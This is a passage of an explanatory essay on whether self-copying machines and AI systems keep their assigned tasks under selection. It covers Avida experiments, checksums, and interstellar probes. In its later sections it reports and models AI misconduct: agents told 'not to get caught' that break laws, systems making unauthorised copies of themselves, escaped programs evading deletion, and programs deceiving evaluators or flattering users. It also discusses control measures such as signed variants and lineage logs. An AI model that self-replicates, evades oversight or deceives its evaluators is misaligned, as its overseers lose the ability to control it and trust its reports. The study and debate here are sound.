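| Avida | Processor time | Complex logic operations evolve | None evolve, and populations lose most of those they had |
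| MONEE | A new life in a robot body | Robots collect pucks, even at a cost to their lifespan | Robots avoid pucks that shorten their lives |
| Cicala and colleagues | Chances to interact | Compact copiers that also solve tasks | Compact copiers evolve more slowly |

Some entries in the last column are better evidence for the argument than others. In the Avida world with no rewards, the task never appeared, but that could mean only that it is hard to evolve by chance. Withdrawing rewards in Avida gives better evidence, because the programs then lost abilities they already had. Haasdijk's poisonous pucks are also useful evidence, because the robots evolved away from the task when doing it only put them at a disadvantage.

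In every case where selection favored the task, the experimenter controlled something the programs could not get any other way. An Avida program cannot build a second processor, a MONEE controller cannot make itself a robot, and a program in the Z80 grid cannot start an interaction on its own. The task did not have to be a condition for reproduction, and programs that failed it still got some processor time or a 30% chance to interact. As in the demand model, it was enough for b to exceed a.

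The experimenters also controlled the measurement. In MONEE a robot reports its own puck count to the egg, and the count is accurate only because evolution can change just the 54 numbers of the neural network. If a mutation could raise the count directly, selection would favour it over any improvement in collecting pucks. Avida and the Z80 grid check answers to small problems in logic and arithmetic, which a computer can do without error and with very little computation.

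Tierra suggests how such control could fail. In one long run, a program evolved that doubled its share of processor time, although Ray's slicer was meant to set each program's share. Other programs captured their neighbours' processors. If Ray had gone on to reward useful work with processor time, as he planned, programs could have used either method to get the reward without doing the work.

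## Whether exact copying would stop selection

Natural selection can remove the assigned task only if machines inherit differences in how much of it they do. Bacteria and viral RNA cannot avoid such differences, but engineers might design machines that avoid them. If every machine carried the same description and built exactly what that description specified, no machine would skip the task, however much it slowed copying.

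Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that well-designed nanodevices, machines built atom by atom, would hardly evolve. He objects to inferring selection whenever things compete for limited resources and pass on their characteristics, because this ignores how strong the selection is. The first term of the Price equation is the covariance between a characteristic and reproductive success, which shrinks as the machines become more alike. Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but the new ones resemble their parents so loosely that he expects the effects of selection to disappear after about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases, so a useful gene lasts long enough to spread. Nanodevices could copy their instructions at least as accurately, so Yudkowsky would stop their evolution by removing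 variation.

### Checking the description

His method, taken from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, is to encrypt the instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles all of them. Each device passes on the instructions in encrypted form and decodes them only to build. A device with miscopied instructions would decode them into nonsense and build nothing.

Freitas and Merkle suggest a checksum, a number that the machine calculates from the description and compares with the correct value. If the two differ, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

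If the check value is 256 bits long and a corrupted description produces an effectively random value, the chance that it matches the correct one is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Among 10⁴⁰ corrupted copies, the expected number of undetected errors is therefore about 10⁻³⁷. For comparison, a trillion machines each making one corrupted copy every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10³⁰. For practical purposes, a working check of this kind catches every accidental error in the description.

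Encryption needs more care because it works only if the designers encrypt the whole description as one piece. Many common methods instead encrypt data in separate blocks, so a wrong bit spoils only a small part of the decoded text. If that part described the desalination unit, the machine would build a copy that could reproduce but not desalinate water.

### Designs that do not tolerate change

Designers could also make random changes fatal. According to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a system can evolve only if it tolerates, and sometimes benefits from, many small uncoordinated changes. Mechanical designs rarely meet this requirement. A wider pipe, for example, is useless unless the valves, fittings and supports are wider too.

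A short reply, the Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, points out that variation arises in the description, not in the finished machine. A highly compressed description might give the pipe's diameter once and let the machine work out the other dimensions, so one error would change all the parts together. Freitas and Merkle recommend a blueprint, which lists the parts and how they fit, over a recipe of building steps, because an error in an early step of a recipe can alter everything that follows. Von Neumann, who wanted his machines to evolve, preferred the recipe.

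Drexler and his critic disagree about whether random changes could improve a machine, but a machine could lose its assigned task without any coordinated changes. In von Neumann's design, the copying equipment works as well without the device F. A brittle design protects the task only if damage that stops the machine from doing it also stops the copying.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested whether programs that copy themselves can always evolve. They generated three billion random Avida programs, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 instructions, and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could too. They let each one evolve in ten populations of 3,600 programs for 1,000 generations. Most more than doubled their fitness by copying faster. About 3 percent did not, and LaBar and colleagues call these evolutionarily sterile.

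Failing to double in fitness is a much weaker condition than being unable to change, so the 3 percent can't be used to estimate how often a design would be safe. The programs also arose by chance, whereas engineers would choose theirs. LaBar and colleagues included one hand-written program, 15 instructions long, in a second experiment that rewarded logic operations. Each of the 58 random programs of that length evolved at least one operation in at least one of ten runs, while the hand-written program did so in only one. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, that deliberate designs contain precise patterns that break easily. However, this is a single program, and most Avida experiments have started from hand-written programs, which evolve readily.

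When LaBar and colleagues switched off all random errors, only the six shortest programs copied themselves perfectly. The copying procedures of the 164 longer ones still repeated, added or left out instructions, in the same way every time. Exact copying therefore requires a procedure that reproduces the whole program unchanged, as well as the absence of random errors.

### Instructions from outside

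A machine cannot miscopy a description it does not carry. In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle adopt for their own molecular assembler, a central computer sends building instructions to many simple constructors, for instance as pulses of pressure. Each constructor carries out the instructions as they arrive and does not store the plan. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, where the nucleus sends out RNA messages and up to ten million ribosomes make proteins from them. They call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot work without the signal.

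Every generation gets its instructions from the same central computer, so errors cannot accumulate from parent to offspring. An error in that computer would reach all the constructors at once. The owner could lose the whole output, but not through selection, because no constructor would have an advantage over the others. A constructor could still develop a fault of its own. If it missed the signal for the desalination unit, it would save the effort that unit takes, and the fault could spread if it also built constructors that missed the signal.

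The Foresight Institute included both kinds of protection in its nanotechnology guidelines, which it drew up in 1999 and 2000 with Freitas and Merkle among the participants. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines called for error-free copying of information, encryption that randomises a faulty blueprint, and dependence on broadcast signals or on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. In version 4, the Institute advises builders to avoid self-reproducing machines altogether, because factories of simpler machines can do the work, and to make any they do build "incapable of evolutionary change". Developers score their own compliance from 0 to 5, so the guidelines protect only against mistakes by people who choose to follow them.

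### When one fault is enough

Yudkowsky's conditions for strong cumulative selection concern the evolution of complex adaptations. A reader commenting on his essay objects that a population can change in important ways without them. The reader imagines nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit switches the copying off. If one nanobot produces offspring without a working circuit, those offspring keep copying themselves after the other nanobots have stopped.

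The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the assigned task, because a single error can disable it. The commenter's mutant would spread much faster than a machine that saves a tenth of its effort by idling. If the mutant's line doubles each generation while the rest stay constant, one mutant would outnumber a million others after 20 generations. To stop selection, exact copying would have to prevent even the first such fault.

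### When the checker fails

The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ assumes that the checker works, but a checker can break. A machine with a broken checker would normally still produce offspring with working ones, because its tape still describes a working checker. If an offspring's tape contained an error, its checker would detect the error before the next copy. A lasting escape therefore requires both that the parent's checker breaks and that one of its unchecked tapes contains an error that disables the offspring's checker.

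If each fault has a one-in-a-million chance per copy and the two are independent, both occur in one copy in 10¹², far more often than one in 10⁷⁷. For the two million machines in Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan, the chance of an escape would still be only about 1 in 500,000. A population of 10²⁰, the number of bacteria in the large fermentation tank, would have a hundred million escapes per generation. A second checker would make escapes at least a million times rarer, unless a single cause, such as a burst of radiation or a design flaw, disabled both checkers.

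A line that has lost its checker saves the time that checking takes. For a digital description the saving is small, because an ordinary computer can check a gigabyte in a few seconds, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the time a machine needs if it copies itself in a day. In the model of workers and idlers, a line with that advantage would need more than 500 years of daily doubling to grow from one in a million to half of the population.

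But the line can spread without this time saving. Its copying errors now go undetected, so one of its members may eventually lose the desalination unit. That machine's descendants gain the full tenth of a worker's effort, and the loss of the checker spreads with them. The objection that a machine can skip its checks is therefore serious for very large populations but weak for small populations with several independent checkers.

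Encrypting the description as a single piece avoids much of the problem. A machine cannot build anything until it has decoded its instructions, so one with a broken decoder leaves no copies. To lose the encryption and still reproduce, a machine would have to pass on decoded instructions and also build offspring that could use them without a decoder. A random fault is unlikely to do both.

### Faults outside the description

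Faults can also pass from one machine to the next through the hardware. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warns that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect even though the blueprint is unchanged. Yudkowsky compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way.

He doubts that they would matter much. In his example, a device normally copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a defect that saves one carbon atom cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. With an advantage of one part in a hundred million, the defective line would take a hundred million generations to double its share relative to the others. No growing population could last that long. But his conclusion depends on the saving being tiny. If an arm could not install the desalination unit and built other arms that could not install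 it either, the machines with these arms might save a tenth of their effort.

Such a defect can spread without passing to every copy. In the earlier example, an idler left 2 machines a day and a worker about 1.87. A defect that makes machines idle would therefore gain on the workers if more than about 93 percent of an idler's copies inherited it. Below that level, idlers would produce too many working copies to increase their share. The loose resemblance that Yudkowsky describes in corporations would not meet this condition, but a mould or template that passes on its own shape might.

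Digital codes cannot detect a physical defect that leaves the description intact. The online article *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) says that physical errors call for measurement, feedback control and quality testing instead. An inspector could measure each new arm against the description rather than against the arm that built it, so that defects do not accumulate. Inspection takes much more time and equipment than checking a file, so a line of machines that skipped it could multiply faster, provided that most of its copies still worked.

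Selection could also act on memory. If machines pass on what they learn from their surroundings, their memories will differ, so no fixed check value can verify them. A seashore plant might learn to keep its pumps off because it then recharges sooner. If it passed this habit to its offspring, the loss of the task could spread without any error in copying. Freitas and Merkle warn that safety falls as replicators gather more varied information and pass more versatile memories to their offspring.

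A designer could start each new machine with an empty memory, but the machine would have to learn everything again. That may be acceptable in a factory but a drawback elsewhere. According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, a NASA study team concluded in 1980 that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. Habits that a machine learns but does not pass on to its offspring would meet this need without creating heritable variation.

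### Changes made on purpose

Some machines might redesign their offspring. *More Recent Developments* describes a 1991 paper in which Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin discuss artificial organisms that would deliberately change their own genetic material and so evolve faster. The AI systems in Harris's model also design their successors. A checksum would not prevent this, because a machine that writes a new description can also calculate a new checksum for it.

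Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, thinks engineers could easily prevent this. A machine would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and its builders could restrict each of these abilities, for example by storing its control system in memory it cannot change. But Ellery also says that adapting to unfamiliar surroundings requires a capacity to learn or evolve. The restrictions are therefore easiest to accept where the surroundings are predictable.

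Builders could use a digital signature, a check value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any machine can verify. The machines could then propose new designs, but only people with the key could approve them. Copies of an approved design would again be exact, and the risk would come from the designs people approve. If the machines hold the key, premise 2 is true by design, and perfect copying makes no difference.

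### When there are too many errors

So far, an error has mattered because it might free a machine from its task. Frequent errors can also destroy a line of machines altogether. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose that a description has L symbols and that each has a chance ε of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − ε)ᴸ ≈ exp(−εL).

If the original design leaves σ times as many copies as the altered designs around it, it keeps its place only while σQ > 1, or

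εL < ln σ.

This is the error threshold. Beyond it, errors replace the original design faster than its advantage can restore it, so selection can no longer preserve or build on the design. For a description of a billion bits and a twofold advantage, ε must be below about one error in 1.4 billion bits. The same inequality determines whether Avida programs keep a rewarded routine, but here it applies to the whole description.

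Crossing the threshold does not always mean extinction, because altered machines may still copy themselves. In a brittle design, however, any error stops a machine from reproducing. If each working machine builds two copies before it wears out, the line dies out unless more than half of the copies are perfect. A brittle design thus makes evolution less likely but extinction more likely, and the builders need accurate copying to avoid both.

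### Probes between the stars

The debate over interstellar probes applies these ideas to very long periods. In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that any intelligent species interested in interstellar communication would eventually build a self-reproducing probe. Each probe would build more probes from the materials of the star system it reached and send them on. The probes could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Since nobody has found one here, Tipler concluded that no other such species exists.

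The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that prudent civilisations would not build such machines, because their unlimited multiplication would endanger everyone. Ellery rejects this because the technology is so useful and because the argument fails if even one civilisation goes ahead. Exact copies of a probe with no limit on its reproduction would also multiply without end, so the danger does not require evolution. But if the builders set a limit, exact copying would matter, because copying errors could remove the limit from the probe's remote descendants.

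Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests a different reason the probes are missing, which is that their lineages deteriorate over generations. He draws on a problem biologists studied in the 1960s and 1970s. Ribosomes make proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it does in living cells. Tools that build tools could also get worse with each generation, even if the probe's software never changed.

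Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which a probe's working order after n generations is S = qⁿ, with q = 0.95. Building the next probe takes 425/(S − 0.1) years, so copying stops once S falls to 0.1. The stars are 5 light years apart, and each flight lasts 500 years.

| Generation | Distance from home in light years | Working order | Years needed to build a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
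| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 45 | 225 | Below 10% | Copying has stopped |

The probes cover the first 100 light years in about 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years.

Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that avoids this decline, but he thinks nobody would want one. He argues that the builders have limited lifespans and care most about results from nearby stars. They would leave out quality checks and accept less accurate parts because this makes the probe smaller and faster to copy. So for Kowald, the builders would give up accuracy for size and speed before selection had acted on any probe. His claim about what every civilisation would want is open to the objection that Ellery makes to Sagan and Newman, since one exception would be enough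 to refute it.

The toy model also gives every copy in a generation the same defects. It includes the Price equation's transmission term but not its selection term. If each probe instead built two copies, one perfect and one that lost 10 percent, the average loss would still be 5 percent, but an unbroken line of perfect probes would continue indefinitely and copy faster than the others. In generation 45, more than a third of all lines would still be able to reproduce. Variation between copies, which endangers the assigned task, can thus save a lineage from gradual decline.

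Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication as faithful as the builders wish. But these codes protect only the description of the machine. Kowald's errors occur in cutting, welding and assembly, and accurate measurement would address them better.

Ellery also expects little evolution because 24 generations would produce about 424 billion probes, enough for the whole galaxy. However, this estimate leaves out distance. He assumes each flight lasts 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which covers ten light years, so 24 generations would reach only 240 light years. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years would take about 10,000 generations.

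That is plenty of time for a small difference to matter. In Kowald's setting, suppose a probe spends 50 of its first 500 years at each star on the survey its builders want. A probe that inherits a fault that makes it skip the survey leaves for the next star after 450 years. Including the flight, each step takes it 950 years instead of 1,000, so it gets one more star ahead of the others every 19,000 years. Its descendants would reach new stars first and use the materials there, but they would send the builders no surveys.

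## Whether people who control the copying would keep the task in place

Dairy farmers keep their herds productive, even though calves differ from their parents, by breeding from the cows that give the most milk. Owners of self-reproducing machines could likewise let designs vary and copy only those that do the assigned task. Copying errors would still produce some machines that do not do the task, but the owners would not copy them.

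Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued since 2023 about whether people can keep this much control over artificial intelligence. Companies already build new AI systems out of older ones, keep the versions that do well and drop the rest. The dispute is about which traits this selection favours and how long people will keep making the choice.

### Competition among companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will gradually take the choice away from people. He expects AI development to meet Lewontin's conditions because there will be many systems, some will spread better than others, and companies will copy the features of the successful ones.

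He illustrates this with a hypothetical story. Companies give their AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, different goals and restrictions. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it sometimes earns more. Rivals copy it or lose business. After the agents go months without a mistake, companies stop checking their work to save money, and hand them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, and people have little influence on how the systems vary or which ones are selected.

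Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, by which he means they will have no motivation to cooperate with people. A few careful developers would not prevent this, because less restricted agents would outcompete theirs.

Unlike the idle desalination plants, these agents do profitable work very well, but they lose the restriction that came with it. In the demand model, the return on the work (b) is high, while obeying the law takes effort that no customer pays for, so the outcome depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns a company 100 dollars and the authorities catch one case in fifty, a fine of 5,000 dollars cancels the gain on average. With a smaller fine, companies have a reason to copy the agent that breaks the rule. Hendrycks also thinks that people can change these pressures, and he proposes constraints on what agents may do and institutions that encourage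 cooperation.

### Dogs, cats and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. In the forum version, they agree that the market constantly weeds out unsuccessful AI systems, but they deny that this makes the survivors selfish. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers breeding and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

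They separate the two with a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009, called a Darwinian space. It works like a graph with several axes, each measuring one feature of an evolving population. Populations near one corner are paradigm cases of natural selection, and others are marginal. For example, a computer virus that spreads without changing is marginal because its copies don't vary. The cells of a growing animal are also marginal, because differences in fitness don't determine which of them multiply.

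Godfrey-Smith's axes include how faithful copying is, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich draw four main contrasts.

| Dimension | Paradigmatic natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a large redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from unrelated systems, as developers borrow ideas |
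| Source of variation | Undirected errors and recombination | Largely engineers who can predict some of the effects |
| Selection | Blind | People with purposes of their own |

Not all of these contrasts would protect an assigned task. Large redesigns interrupt the slow build-up of complex adaptations, but a single change can stop a machine doing its task, for example by switching off its desalination unit. Borrowing mixes lines of descent, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens natural selection, but it can also spread a trait faster. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks compares it to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. He reports a suggestion that a language model could work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that does it.

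Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. The Price equation applies in the same way whether a farmer or the sea determines which machines leave copies. But a farmer can make the covariance between how well a machine does the task and how many copies it leaves positive, and there is no reason to expect the sea to do so.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

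They point out that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Controlled reproduction preserves whatever traits the controllers reward, so it keeps the assigned task only if they want the task done and can tell which machines are doing it.

Their reassurance also depends on human supervision. If AI systems copied themselves without it, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, Boudry and Friederich would expect blind selection to take over and put human societies in grave danger. They add that a system outside human control might still plan its successors by its own criteria, so its evolution need not be blind. That would help the original owner only if those criteria included the task.

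### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines the term as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open surroundings. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral systems.

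Both sides think that breeding can be much safer than autonomous reproduction and that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry and his critics also agree that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence, since an evolving system could be dangerous well below that level. The two sides disagree about how reliable breeding is when the thing being bred is intelligent, whether present-day AI development still counts as breeding, and how bad an escape would be.

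#### Selecting for intelligence

Müller and colleagues object that the analogy with farm animals is misleading. People bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that hardly affect whether a farmer can control them. But people will select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that engineers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that although these programs now far surpass every grandmaster, they have not become harder to control.

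The chess example shows that a machine can become more capable without developing a drive to escape. But a chess program acts only on the board, so getting around its programmers has never helped it win. An agent that runs a business deals with customers, inspectors and its own supervisors, and its owner may reward it for handling them well. A desalination plant would be closer to the chess program. Whether selection for ability makes a machine harder to control therefore depends on the task.

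People who control the copying also have to judge the machines they copy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss rare and catastrophic failures. By a standard statistical rule, if a design passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. If a million copies each face one comparable situation a day, up to 300 could fail daily. Passing a million tests without failing would lower that limit to three a day, provided the tests resembled the real situations.

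#### Many breeders

Anyone can download and modify an open-weights model, an AI system whose developer has published its internal numbers. Müller and colleagues think that the resulting mixture of hobbyists, companies and criminals looks more like an ecology than animal husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for whatever keeps people watching or gets past filters, and an attacker may select for offensive capability.

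Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders who acted independently and often without a plan. Because people's preferences differ so much, he thinks it less likely that all AI systems would evolve in the same selfish direction. An attacker who breeds a harmful program still does so for a human purpose.

This reply answers the claim that many breeders amount to blind selection, but the original owner's task still disappears as soon as copies go to people who want something else. Having many breeders also makes an escape more likely. If each of 1,000 operators independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a self-copying program, the chance of at least one release in a year would be 63 percent. Dog breeding does not have this problem, because one lost dog does not start a population.

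#### How close autonomous reproduction is

Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem case. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and uses a language model to write a modified version. It then tests the new agent and may later use it as a parent. The agents also get better at rewriting agents.

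Boudry sees the same system as breeding. People chose the programming problems used as tests, and success on them largely determines which agents become parents. No agent can reproduce outside the experiment. He is right that people control reproduction in this case. The example shows that people can let machines produce the variation and still control the selection, though a round depends more heavily on the quality of the tests when nobody looks at the results.

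In a letter to the journal, Boudry wrote that the paper overstates how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues answered in July 2026 that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves. They concede that this did not result from evolution, but they think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. To evolve, a program that copies itself once would still have to find computing power for its copies, pass on variations and avoid deletion for many generations. Self-copying is the first of the argument's five premises and does not establish the other four.

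Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, a reference to the coronavirus pandemic. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over an immense period, whereas people have controlled the selection of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues accept this difference, but their comparison is about prevention. Experts knew before the pandemic how new diseases pass from animals to people, and stricter rules could have blocked those routes. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is a principle about when to act, not evidence of how probable the danger is.

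#### Deleting what has escaped

If programs escaped, people would try to delete them. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. If each clean-up deleted 99.9 percent of ordinary escaped programs but only half of those that can hide, it would multiply the ratio of hiders to the rest by 500. If one program in a million could hide at the start, hiders would outnumber the others by 125 to 1 after three clean-ups.

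Boudry thinks some AI systems are likely to go feral eventually, and he accepts that eradicating them would probably be very hard. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe. The defenders would have obedient AI systems to help them. He thinks the race would threaten humanity's existence only if an escaped system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

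The arms race would be bad for an owner even if Boudry is right about its outcome. The surviving programs would be those that copied themselves and evaded deletion, and nobody would reward them for the work they once did. An escaped population could therefore stop doing its assigned task without ever endangering anyone.

### Knowing when breeding has ended

The line between breeding and autonomous reproduction is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which side a system is on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose an assessment of whether an AI system and its surroundings contain a working evolutionary loop. It covers five properties:

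- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging its parts;
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales, user attention or success at avoiding removal;
- what it can reach, including cloud computers, robots and the internal procedures of institutions.

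The first four correspond closely to the conditions for natural selection. The fifth concerns what a machine can gather for itself, which is *a* in the demand model. An AI system that can write its own successor but cannot obtain a computer to run it on still depends on its owner. Rana and Singh would therefore forbid systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They also want developers to sign each variant so that it can be revoked, to log risky actions independently, and to test whether the system still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions.

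Developers would also have to keep lineage records listing which prompts, memories, tools and modifications went into each version. An owner could use these records, along with data on how much work each version did and how many copies it left, to calculate the covariance in the Price equation directly. A negative covariance would show that selection had begun to work against the task, perhaps long before output fell. In the model of workers and idlers, output hardly changed during the first 150 days.

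Rana and Singh give no numbers for their thresholds, and several of the thresholds are simple prohibitions. Their rules also depend on developers complying. Someone who modifies a downloaded model at home may not keep records, and an escaped program will not keep them either.

Müller and colleagues recommend central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports their safety measures against self-replicating AI and thinks a ban on autonomous self-replicators would probably be right, though he considers the danger less urgent.

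### When the machines design their successors

Breeders normally choose among offspring that arose by chance. An AI system could instead design its successor, and people would then choose only whether to run it. Harris built his mathematical model for this situation, in which people hand out the computing power and the programs determine their successors.

He represents the possible programs as an infinite tree, in which each program branches to the successors it might design and no branch leads back to an earlier program. There is ample room for such a tree, since the number of programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Biological mutation, by contrast, mostly makes small changes that later mutations can reverse.

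Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m at time t, and let fₘ be its fitness, the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Qₙₘ is the probability that the successor m designs is program n. The next generation then contains

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ·fₘ·yₘ(t).

People control f but not Q. They can refuse to run a successor, but they cannot dictate what a given program will suggest.

In this model, average fitness can fall forever. Suppose each program designs just one possible successor, which is always slightly worse than the program that designed it. People can give the successor less computing power, but however good their judgement, they have nothing better to choose.

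Early success can still mislead people who have several lines to choose from. Suppose that two programs start with equal amounts of computing power. The first has a fitness of 3, but each generation of its successors is 10 percent less fit than the last. The second has a fitness of 2, and so do all its successors. After four generations, the first line is 2.7 times as large as the second. By the ninth generation it is smaller, and after twenty it is less than a hundred-thousandth of the second line's size.

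Harris measures this long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.

The exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation. In the example it is zero for the first program and 2 for the second. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. If all the exponents exist, any line whose exponent is lower than the founding program's eventually shrinks to a vanishing share of the population. Selection therefore favours programs that design good designers, and a program's own performance is only part of that.

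#### The locking condition

Harris then asks what would make fitness rise to the highest level the programs can reach. It is not enough for every program to have a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Suppose that η is one half, programs have a fitness of 2, and half of the successors are useless. Each generation doubles the population and then loses half of it, so the line does not grow. In general, this condition guarantees a long-run growth factor of only η times the highest reachable fitness.

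The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one that starts a line of descendants just like it. The line then pays the price of η only once. If the program has fitness f, the locked part of its descendants after t generations amounts to

η·fᵗ.

As t grows, the constant η matters less, and the line's growth factor approaches f. If fitness is 2 and the chance of locking is only 1 percent, the locked line would take about 90 generations to overtake a rival that grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound and this condition holds, the population concentrates on the highest reachable fitness.

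Yudkowsky wanted all machines to be copied exactly so that selection would have nothing to act on. But when the machines already differ, exact copying of the fittest helps selection settle on one design, whatever made that design the fittest. If people allocate computing power strictly by how well a program does its assigned task, the surviving design will be very good at that task. Programs in Harris's model cannot get computing power any other way, so his breeders have the complete control that Müller and colleagues call for.

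### When deceiving the evaluator earns copies

People with complete control over copying can still reward the wrong thing. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best. Boudry remarks that the pressure for helpful AI has produced annoyingly sycophantic systems. Users who want good advice but keep choosing the assistant that flatters them are selecting for flattery.

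Harris analyses the case in which deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness. In the simplest form, fitness is the sum of real usefulness and successful deception:

f = u + d.

Other things being equal, a program gets more computing power if it is more useful or more deceptive. Selection therefore keeps programs doing their task, but it also favours deception, which their owners never asked for.

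Harris's sum does not specify whether deception takes effort away from the work. Suppose it does, and that both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. If a program puts a share x of its effort into the task and the rest into deception, its usefulness is √x and its gain from deception is k·√(1 − x), where k measures how easily the evaluators are fooled. Its fitness, the sum of the two, is highest when x = 1/(1 + k²).

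| Gain from deception (k) | Effort left for the task | Real usefulness | Usefulness as the evaluators see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The evaluators think their programs are improving while the real output falls. With k = 0.5, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by about 12 percent per generation, so deceptive programs would need about 124 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. To stop them, the evaluators would have to detect and discard more than about 10.6 percent of the deceptive programs in each generation. Even a moderately good detector could protect the task if the advantage were this small.

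Boudry and Friederich doubt that evolution would produce deceptive AI systems. They argue that an AI system must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness from a breeder, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that small increases in selfishness would have to accumulate over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against them.

The circularity objection works against stories about a scheming machine, but Harris's result does not depend on scheming. Farmers spared the barnyard grass that came to look like rice, although the grass had no intentions. If a program tends for any reason to make its work look better than it is, people will copy it more than its work deserves. The second objection is stronger, because it depends on how well designers detect the problem. Boudry also cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment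 tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers want. Scores would rise if the models became better behaved, but also if developers selected models that were good at the tests.

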